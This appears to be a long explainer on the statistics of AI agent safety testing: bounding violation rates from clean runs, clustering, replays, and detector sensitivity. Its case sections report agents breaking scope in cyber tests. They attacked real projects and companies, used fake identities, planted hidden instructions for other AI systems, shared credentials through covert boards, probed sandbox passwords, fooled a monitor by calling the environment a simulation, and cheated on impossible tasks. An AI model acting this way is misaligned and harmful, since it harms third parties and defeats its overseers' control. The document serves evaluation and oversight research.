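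Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software against a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in about 10 billion hours. With a single copy running, it would take 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, this requirement means a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^−15 per input.

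Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the problem. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A developer who retrains an agent after a violation faces the same difficulty, because the earlier clean runs came from a different version.

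AI agents are easier to copy than flight computers, so more of their testing can be done in parallel. Ruling out a violation rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 agents working in parallel could finish them in a month. For a rate of one in a billion, the same agents would need 86 years. Parallel testing can therefore rule out lower violation rates, but extremely low ones remain impractical to test. Butler and Finelli make a similar exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they operate. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take only 16 days.

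Analysing the program can also reduce the amount of testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone needs about 3 billion failure-free executions to establish a failure rate of one in a billion. Symbolic analysis reasons about a program's code without running it on each input. If it settles what happens for all but 1% of inputs, the number of executions needed falls by a factor of 100. It is much less clear how to do this for a large language model than for a conventional program.

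Jones and colleagues instead try to forecast rare failures from more common ones. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model shows an unwanted behaviour, so a query can provide information even when no failure appears. They then transform the ten highest probabilities, fit a line relating the transformed values to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

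In experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They are useful as a warning but much weaker than a confidence bound. They also depend heavily on which queries are in the test. An evaluator of agents would have to run each task many times to estimate its probability of a violation.

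The remaining option is to avoid requiring such low failure rates from software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers must achieve any further safety by other means, such as separate protection systems.

### How much should a clean result change a decision?

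Someone deciding whether to release an agent may want to know how strongly a clean result favours an acceptable violation rate over an unacceptable one. Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research laboratory, measures this in a July 2026 preprint with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at the other. She expresses the ratio in bits, and each bit is a factor of two.

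After 520 clean trials, the likelihood ratio between rates of 0.5% and 1% is about 14, as mentioned earlier, or 3.8 bits. Between 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3, or 0.4 bits. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so an evaluator who starts with even odds would end up 93% sure that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, but only 56% sure that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

How much evidence is enough depends on the loss from each possible error. Let L be the loss from releasing an agent with the unacceptable rate, divided by the loss from needlessly delaying one with the acceptable rate. Releasing the agent has the lower expected loss when the odds that it has the unacceptable rate are below 1/L. If these odds were O before the test, the clean result justifies release only if it multiplies them by less than 1/(L × O).

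Kaur describes a regulator who starts with even odds that the agent is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. A clean result must then reduce those odds to 1 in 100 to justify release. In this example, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

| Unacceptable rate | Acceptable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
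| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

The 520 clean trials would justify release at the 1% rate only if the cost ratio were below about 14. If the regulator had started with prior odds of 1 to 9 that the agent had the unacceptable rate, 478 clean trials would be enough instead of 915.

The same calculation shows which rates are too low for a feasible test. When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, the lowest unacceptable rate that N clean trials can test for is approximately 2 × ln(L × O)/N. For the regulator, this is about 0.9% with 1,000 trials and 0.009% with 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger tests of the same kind and look for other evidence when the rate is below this limit. She thinks critics of safety tests give clean results too little credit for rates above it.

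Where the boundary falls depends partly on which rates are compared. The regulator would need about half as many trials if the acceptable rate were zero, and about five times as many if it were nine-tenths of the unacceptable rate. Tests that make violations more likely in unsafe agents than in safe ones can also provide more evidence per trial.

Wider use makes an unsafe release more harmful. If the agent is used 100 times as much and a delay is no more harmful than before, L rises from 100 to 10,000, but the number of clean trials needed to distinguish a violation rate of 1% from one of 0.5% only doubles, to 1,829. The larger problem is that a rate of 0.5% may no longer be acceptable, since it would produce 500 violations in 100,000 uses. The regulator would then have to compare lower rates, which takes far more clean trials.

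## How many independent runs are there really?

The bounds so far count every clean run as separate evidence, which often makes them too low. Suppose the coding agent's 500 clean runs came from 20 tasks with 25 runs each. If fixing a bug gives the agent no reason to leave the repository, it will probably stay inside all 25 times, and the later runs add little to the first. In the extreme case, all runs of a task have the same outcome. The log then contains only 20 separate observations, and the upper bound on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, instead of 0.6%.

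A cluster is a group of runs whose outcomes tend to agree because they share something, such as a task, a prompt template, an environment or a model. The 0.6% bound still holds for a claim about only these 20 tasks, provided the agent's behaviour varies independently from one run of a task to the next. Claims about the wider population of tasks need a correction for clustering.

### The design effect

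Statisticians measure agreement within clusters with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than two runs of different tasks, and 1 if runs of the same task always agree.

If the overall violation rate is p and one run of a task contains a violation, the probability that another run of that task also contains one is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, this is 10.9%. A correlation of only 0.1 therefore makes a second violation on the same task about eleven times as likely as a violation on a new one.

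The effect on the evidence follows from the variance of the violation count:

1. Let the variance of one run's outcome be v. If the m runs of a task were independent, the variance of their total would be m × v.
2. Correlation adds ρ × v for every ordered pair of runs, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs.
3. The variance is therefore m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is larger than before by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

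Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry about as much information. With 25 runs per task and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 500 runs have an effective sample size of about 147. The exact formula for zero violations then gives an upper bound of about 2% on the violation rate.

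Repeating the same tasks more often has a limited benefit. With 20 tasks, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/ρ, which is 200 at ρ = 0.1, however many times the evaluator runs each task.

### The beta-binomial model

Using the effective sample size in the formula for zero violations is an approximation. The bound depends on the probability that the count of violations is zero, and the design effect describes only the variance of the count, which alone doesn't determine that probability.

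The beta-binomial model calculates this probability directly. It assumes that each task has its own violation probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average violation rate is p = a/(a + b), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Once a task has its probability, its runs are independent. The probability that all m runs of one task are clean is

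b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

The first factor is the probability that the first run is clean. Each later factor is the probability that the next run is clean if all earlier runs of the task were clean too, and this probability rises with every clean run. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the first run of a task has a 1% chance of a violation, but if the first 24 runs are clean, the 25th has a 0.27% chance.

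For 20 tasks, the evaluator raises the product to the power of 20, assumes a value for ρ, and solves for the p that makes the result 5%. The table gives the resulting bounds on p for 500 clean runs on 20 tasks.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 403 | 0.74% | 0.67% |
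| 0.1 | 3.4 | 147 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 61 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 38 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The beta-binomial bounds are lower for intermediate correlations, but they depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. If instead about 15% of tasks each have an 11.5% chance of a violation per run and the rest have none, the correlation is still 0.1, but the bound is 1.7%. This is the least favourable pattern for that correlation, so the shortcut's 2.0% is conservative here.

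### Why a clean result can't show the correlation

Evaluators estimate ρ by checking whether violations recur on the same tasks, which they can't do with a clean result because it contains no violations. Nor is a clean result evidence against a high correlation. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.6% would produce 500 clean runs about 5% of the time if the runs were independent, but 89% of the time if all runs of the same task had the same outcome.

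The evaluator must therefore assume a value for ρ or estimate it from other data, such as tests of an older model or runs with a more tempting prompt. If the clean result concerns only completed violations, attempted ones can also be used. Suppose an older model committed violations in 10% of its runs on the same kind of task, and when one run of a task contained a violation, 28% of the other runs of that task did too. Rearranging the earlier formula gives ρ = (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.2. If the new agent's runs are equally correlated, its 500 clean runs have an effective sample size of 86, which gives an upper bound of 3.4% on its violation rate.

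That condition may not hold. The older model may have had a general tendency to break restrictions, whatever the task, while the new model may break them only in the few tasks that contain an unusual trigger. The new model's correlation would then be higher than the old one's.

Published results often leave out the numbers needed to estimate the correlation between responses to the same prompt. In Kaur's example of the Claude 2 model card, 4 of 328 prompts failed, with five responses sampled for each. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to fail, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. A total of 4 would suggest that responses to the same prompt were almost uncorrelated, while 20 would mean that they always agreed. Reporting this total would therefore have helped readers estimate both the rate of harmful responses and the correlation.

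An evaluator with no other data can count tasks instead of runs. As long as the tasks are independent draws from the population, the bound of 13.9% from 20 tasks is valid however correlated the runs of each task are. This is because the probability that all 25 runs of a task are clean can't exceed the probability that the first run is clean.

### Templates, environments and exact repeats

Counting tasks can still overstate the number of independent observations, because tasks can form clusters too. If 500 tasks are rewordings of five templates, and the wording doesn't affect what the agent does, the test has five independent observations and a bound of 45%.

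All 500 runs may also share one environment. That environment may lack a file that would tempt the agent, or a broken tool may stop the agent from going further. At a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same environment, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 500 runs provide about as much evidence about other environments as ten independent runs would. The bound is then 26%. An owner who will use the agent only in the tested environment doesn't need this correction.

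A large number of runs can therefore come from a small number of tasks. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied whether security tests help language models write safer code. They collected 2,705 runs from only 31 tasks by repeating each task with different models, methods and random draws, and they warn that such repeats are not independent units for statistical inference. If a test of tool restrictions had the same structure and found no violations, treating all the runs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.11% on the violation rate, while counting only the tasks would give 9.2%.

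Some of their runs were even more closely related. Several of the methods started from the same first draft of a program and revised it only if it failed a test that the model was allowed to see. In one part of the study, only 21 of 110 drafts failed such a test. These methods returned the other 89 unchanged, so several runs contain the same program. Reusing drafts makes sense for comparing methods, which was the study's purpose, but the duplicates provide no new evidence about how often a model fails.

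Repeating a run under deterministic conditions adds no information. If the evaluator sets the temperature to zero or reuses the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random draws), and the environment responds identically, the second run will copy the first. Five hundred copies of a run with no violation count as one observation, which rules out only violation rates above 95%. Liang and colleagues used five different seeds for the models they ran themselves. The DeepSeek model they accessed over the internet did not accept seeds, so they sent it five separate requests. Using new seeds prevents exact copies, but the runs still share a task.

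Runs on varied tasks can still have a common cause. Kaur, whose results assume approximately independent trials, considers a model that recognises an evaluation and adopts a single strategy for all of it. Every run then reflects that one choice. Adding tasks can make the strategy clearer, but it can't provide more evidence about the model's safety than knowing the strategy would.

### AISI's test of July 2026

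AISI's cyber test of July 2026, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, had several of these problems at once. AISI wanted to compare an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It gave seven models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which they had to break into the simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The unsanctioned actions all took place between 25 and 28 July.

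In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent had first tried permitted methods and failed, then wrongly concluded that the project would give it a way into the simulated network. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, planted hidden instructions for other AI systems, and left accounts and materials for other agents to use. AISI noticed the activity through its general security monitoring and found no evidence that it caused harm.

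AISI attaches several caveats to these results. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber activity. The public cannot use the models in that configuration. The prompt listed which networks were in scope and named several systems as out of scope, as OpenAI describes, but it did not set rules for internet use or prohibit deceiving people.

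Some prompts also mistakenly prohibited access to a network that the intended solution required, so the agent believed it could solve the task only by going out of scope. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such a prompt. These are not the same ten runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet. If both kinds of action counted as violations, Mythos 5 would have committed violations in 9 to 16 of its 43 runs, depending on how many runs appear in both counts.

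The misconfigured prompts made a group of runs more alike because they all gave the agent the same reason to overstep. They don't explain every case, since AISI also saw agents overstep in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### What the count shows about each model

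The 19 actions are a poor basis for a rate because, according to AISI, they were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The table below therefore counts runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained unsanctioned actions, and AISI attributes the remaining run with such actions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The upper bounds assume that the runs were independent.

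| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |
| One of the five, if it had nine runs | 9 | 0 | 0% | 28% |

The overall rate of 8.2% is an average weighted by how many runs each of the seven models received, and it doesn't describe any single model. If every model had received the same number of runs and kept its own rate, the overall rate would have been 3.4%.

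The 6.6% bound has the same limitation, since it applies to the average rate of the five other models, weighted by their runs, and not to each model separately. If the 44 runs were spread as evenly as possible, four of the models would have nine runs each and the fifth would have eight. A model with a true violation rate of 25% would still complete nine runs without a violation 7.5% of the time. Pooling the five results is reasonable if the models are known to behave alike, but Mythos 5 behaved differently from the rest, which is a reason not to assume this.

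The table does not support a ranking of the two models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that AISI does not present its figures as a comparison between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and has not established that the two models faced matching conditions. For example, one model may have received more of the misconfigured prompts. Even under matching conditions, a comparison would have to allow for clustering.

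All 44 clean runs also came from one challenge on two ranges. If the runs were split evenly between the ranges and the correlation within a range was 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 21 × 0.1 = 3.1. The effective sample size would fall to 14, and the pooled bound would rise from 6.6% to 19%. The test included no other kinds of task, such as fixing bugs, so a reader interested in those would have to allow for their absence.

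AISI also reports that no agent in the same test tried to break out of the sandbox. If all 122 runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of attempts would be 2.4%. With 61 runs on each range and a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same range, the bound is 16%. If all runs on a range always had the same outcome, it would be 78%.

Whether this result is clean depends on what counts as an attempt. Leaving aside the most serious run, Anthropic examined the eight others in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of these, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer it was running on. An evaluator could reasonably count that as testing the sandbox.

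### When one run changes another

Runs in a cluster can have similar results without any contact between them, because they share the same task. In AISI's test, some runs also affected others. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials. AISI found that later agents reused them. In one Mythos 5 run, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent deliberately published its account credentials for other agents to find.

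This interference was between models from different developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. In one, it used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, so the action could not have happened in the same form without that agent. In the other, it made attack tools on its own machine reachable from the internet. OpenAI says this action did not use the token. The run might therefore have contained a violation anyway, but its outcome is not independent evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol.

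Some similarities between the runs arose without contact between them. iTnews reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently exposed attack tools to the internet in the same way. This is an example of clustering, in which the same model behaves the same way when given the same challenge. An analysis can use the design effect to allow for clustering if the correlation is known.

Interference is harder to correct for, because it changes the violation rate during the test. An agent might have a 2% chance of a violation in each run until the first violation leaves something useful behind, and a 30% chance in each run after that. Over 43 runs, it has a 42% chance of committing no violations. But if the first violation comes in the tenth run, about ten more will follow on average. The same agent could easily produce 0 or 11 violations, and dividing either count by 43 would not give 2% or 30%.

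A series with no violations is easier to interpret in this example. Only a violation can leave anything behind, so every run in the series took place without leftovers. The usual formula then gives a valid bound on the 2% rate, but the series provides no information about the 30% rate. An owner who runs many agents at once, or lets them share storage, would need to know both rates.

Resetting each agent's computer would not have solved the problem at AISI, because the materials were on public websites. Runs can also share information through internal systems, even if each run starts with a fresh model and an empty folder. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face breach used an internal software store as a message board, where they shared credentials and assignments over several weeks. After OpenAI deleted the board, the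 agents created another by a different method and resumed collaborating.

If the evaluator can work out which runs were in contact, the cautious choice is to count each connected group as one observation. If any run could have affected any other, the whole test may count as a single observation.

### Many replays of one moment

In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident, both including further runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the transcript of the most serious run. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

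AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far and let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

Replays show what an agent does in a known dangerous situation, and that the original attack wasn't a chance result. But they all share the same history, including the failed attempts and mistaken conclusions that led up to the attack, so they form one cluster as evidence about other situations. The 83% is also much higher than the rate for complete runs, because many runs may never reach such a point. To calculate how often Mythos 5 would begin this kind of attack from a fresh start, an evaluator would also need to know how often it reaches that point, which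 the replays can't show because they all start there.

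## Could a violation have happened, and would it have been noticed?

Even fully independent runs can provide less evidence than you would expect from their number. In some runs, the agent can reach its goal without breaking the restriction, so it has no reason to break it. In others, the agent breaks it and nobody notices. The log shows no violation in either kind of run, and doing more of them doesn't add evidence that the agent respects the restriction.

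### Runs in which the restriction mattered

Suppose in 300 of its 500 tasks, the coding agent could fix the bug with the files it already had. In the other 200, the obvious fix needed a package that was missing from the sandbox, so the agent had a reason to look for it online. Only these 200 runs tested whether the agent respects the restriction when it gets in the way. The upper bound on the violation rate in such situations is therefore 3/200, or 1.5%, rather than the 0.6% calculated from all 500 runs.

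The 0.6% bound is still correct for tasks with the same mix. If violations happen only when there is an opportunity, the overall violation rate is the share of runs with an opportunity multiplied by the violation rate in those runs, and 40% of 1.5% is 0.6%. The bound is about 1.35% for an owner whose tasks need something from outside 90% of the time, and far lower for one whose tasks rarely do. If an evaluator reports the number of runs with an opportunity, each owner can do this calculation.

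The evaluator should define an opportunity by the task, not by what the agent did. Suppose one agent reports the missing package and stops in all 200 of its runs. Another agent, also given 200 runs, looks for a way onto the internet in 100 of them and connects in five. If only runs in which the agent looked for a way out count as opportunities, the second agent has a violation rate of 5%, and the first has no rate at all because none of its runs count. If opportunities are defined by the task, all 200 runs count for each agent, and the first agent's rate is 0% and the second's is 2.5%.

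An agent that gets stuck early in a run may also have no opportunity to commit a violation. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of 6,390 test transcripts, found two possible causes of getting stuck, refusals and problems using tools.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic began the review and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' breakout. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises from one outside partner, Irregular.

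The review found three incidents in six runs. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In one run of another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In one run of a third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had noticed anything.

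Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. That would be the rate for runs with an open internet connection only if all 141,006 had one, and how many did is unknown. The table shows the rate for different numbers of runs with an open connection.

| Runs with an open connection | Incidents per run (3 incidents) | Share of runs affected (6 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.002% | 0.004% |
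| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |

Only the first row uses a published number, and the others are hypothetical. Even an exact count of runs with open connections would include some in which the model solved the exercise as intended and had no reason to look elsewhere. The four Opus 4.7 runs went wrong after the model had trouble reaching its simulated target.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* uses another denominator, reporting incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations", usually after hundreds of turns. This figure doesn't isolate runs with an open connection either. The report also says that the exercise with the real company's name led models from several of Irregular's customers to attack the same target.

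The numerator also changed in September, when Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. The July review had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

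Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which makes it less likely that similar incidents remain undiscovered. However, 481 million is even less useful than 141,006 as the denominator for a violation rate. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006, although the models' behaviour had not improved.

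The most reassuring part of the July account was that the research model backed off. In the follow-up, Anthropic replayed the run from that turn, and the model backed off again in only about 5.5% of replays. A single run in which a model had an opportunity to break a restriction and backed off is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

### Creating an opportunity in every run

An evaluator who builds an opportunity for a violation into every task knows that each run contained one. A common method is to make the task impossible to complete within the rules. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on them in a majority of cases.

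Anthropic built similar tests after its incidents. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

These rates are much higher than six in 141,006 because they measure how often a model breaks the rules when it cannot succeed within them. Models in the runs the review counted may never have faced that situation. Anthropic doesn't know how often it arises in real use. If one real task in 1,000 were like the test, a rate of 31% would produce a violation in about 0.03% of all runs. Anthropic also expects the measured rates to be higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the AI system that ran the test tried to provoke bad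 behaviour.

If a test finds no violations, the task may not have allowed any. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of eight Claude models carried it out. Taken alone, this result could mean that the models held back, that they never found the route, or that the simulation was broken. Anthropic also ran a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

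The specially trained version served as a positive control, a case in which the test should detect violations. Its result shows that the route worked and that the scoring could detect an attack. This makes a broken simulation an unlikely explanation for the zeros, though some of the other models may not have found the route.

### When the detector misses violations

Sensitivity is the probability that a detector flags a violation that did occur. If a run contains a violation with probability p and the detector flags it with probability s, the probability of a flagged violation is p × s. The earlier formula for clean results therefore gives a bound on p × s, not on p:

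1. After n runs without a flag, p × s is at most about 3/n.
2. Dividing by s gives an upper bound on p of about 3/(ns).

If the detector catches 80% of violations, the coding agent's 500 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.75% on its violation rate. The bound rises to 1.2% if the detector catches 50%, and to 3% if it catches 20%, which is the same bound that 100 clean runs would give with a detector that caught every violation.

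*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output, on agents that handle customers' transactions. The judge caught about one in five known failure patterns and flagged nothing in the paper's main batch of conversations. The paper concludes that when a judge reports a 0% failure rate, the true rate could still be any size unless independent human data show how much the judge misses.

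The sensitivity must also refer to the same unit as the count. *Catching One in Five* measured sensitivity per pattern of failure, but its corrections required sensitivity per turn of conversation, so it presents them only as rough illustrations. For a bound per run, s is the probability that the detector flags a run containing a violation. This may be higher than the probability of flagging a single prohibited action, since a run with ten such actions gives the detector ten chances.

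When a detector does flag some runs, a standard correction can estimate the true rate. It also uses the detector's specificity, the probability that it leaves a run without a violation unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Flags come from real violations that the detector catches and from clean runs that it flags by mistake, so

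flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of runs, the estimated true violation rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 3.8%. If it flags no runs, the same formula gives −2.6%, which is impossible. If specificity is perfect and no runs are flagged, the estimate is exactly 0%, whether the detector catches 99% of violations or 1%. The correction therefore doesn't help when no runs are flagged, and the upper bound on the true rate should be reported instead.

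*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their authorised scope under pressure to reach a goal, counts violations that software can verify, then adds those that an LLM judge flags in the remaining runs. For example, if software verifies violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, the total is 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 28%. The judge tends to flag too many runs, so *ScopeBench* also reports a corrected total. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, the corrected total in this example would be about 21%. The judge's errors don't affect the verified 10%, which remains a lower limit on the share of these runs with violations.

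People often check an automatic detector by reading what it flagged. CAISI used human review to validate each case of successful cheating it reported from its own agent tests. This removes false alarms but can't reveal violations the detector missed. Reading every transcript is usually impractical, and CAISI used AI reviewers because its evaluators could not have read them all.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted violations

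To measure what a detector misses, an evaluator can plant violations among ordinary runs and count how many the detector finds. The people or systems checking the runs shouldn't know which ones contain planted violations. For the coding agent, the evaluator could add 50 logs in which an agent edits a file outside the repository or contacts an outside server.

If the detector finds all 50 violations, its observed sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity may be lower. The calculation is the same as for clean runs, except that it counts missed violations. A detector with sensitivity s finds all 50 with probability s^50. Setting this to 5% gives s = 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2%, so the evaluator can claim a sensitivity of at least 94% at 95% confidence.

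Dividing the 0.60% bound by 94.2% gives 0.63%, but this combined figure no longer has guaranteed 95% confidence. The bound on flagged violations can be wrong 5% of the time, and so can the bound on sensitivity. Together they may be wrong up to 10% of the time. A simple remedy is to calculate each at 97.5% confidence:

1. For 500 runs without a flag, the upper bound on p × s is 1 − 0.025^(1/500), or 0.735%.
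2. For 50 planted violations found out of 50, the lower bound on s is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound on p of 0.79%, with at least 95% confidence overall.

This method is conservative. Even with a perfect detector, an agent with a violation rate of 0.79% would produce 500 clean runs only 1.9% of the time. The evaluator can also split the permitted error unequally, provided they fix the split beforehand. Allowing 4% for the count and 1% for sensitivity gives a bound of 0.70%.

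The table shows what different results with planted violations would mean for the same 500 clean runs, with the permitted error divided equally.

| Planted violations found | Sensitivity at least | Upper bound on violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 1.06% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% | 0.79% |
| 200 of 200 | 98% | 0.75% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% | 1.11% |
| 10 of 50 | 10% | 7.3% |

Planting 200 violations instead of 50 barely lowers the bound if the detector finds them all. A detector that misses many is a much bigger problem, and improving it would help more than running the agent more often. If only 200 of the 500 runs offered an opportunity for a violation, finding 50 of 50 planted violations gives a bound of about 2.0% on the violation rate in such situations, more than three times the original 0.6%.

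Other methods also account for uncertainty about the detector. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates a confidence interval for the corrected rate, using a set of examples with known answers to estimate the judge's errors. It also proposes a way to choose those examples that narrows the interval. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a Bayesian calculation that allows for missed cases even when the judge missed none of the known examples. In that paper, the corrected difference between two test conditions could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so it remained unclear which condition had the higher rate.

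### Planted violations have to resemble real ones

A sensitivity of 94% applies only to violations like the planted ones. Suppose all 50 planted violations were connections to outside servers and the detector reads only the network log. It would miss every edit outside the repository, so the clean result puts no limit on how often those edits happen. An evaluator should plant each kind of violation that matters and report the detector's sensitivity to each.

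Violations are harder to plant convincingly in long runs. Irregular explains that logs of cyber exercises are full of suspicious activity, because attacking is the task, and that existing monitoring tools flag much of the legitimate work. The actual incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. A short log with one obvious violation would be a much easier test for the detector.

The agent's written reasoning can also mislead a detector. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after a run, on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had written that its environment was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

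Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's transcript, the monitor found the problem only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or their results. An evaluator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate anything either version flags. The planted violations should then include some where the agent argues that its action is permitted and some where it gives no explanation.

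Monitoring built for other purposes sometimes detects what agents do during a test. In the July incident at AISI, general security monitoring detected the agents' activity, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Logs may also be unreliable if agents can influence them. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed.

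### AISI's study of cheating and self-report

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measures how often models break the rules of its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed, taken to reach a goal by a shortcut or workaround, and it counts attempts as well as successes. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although no prompt told them to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software.

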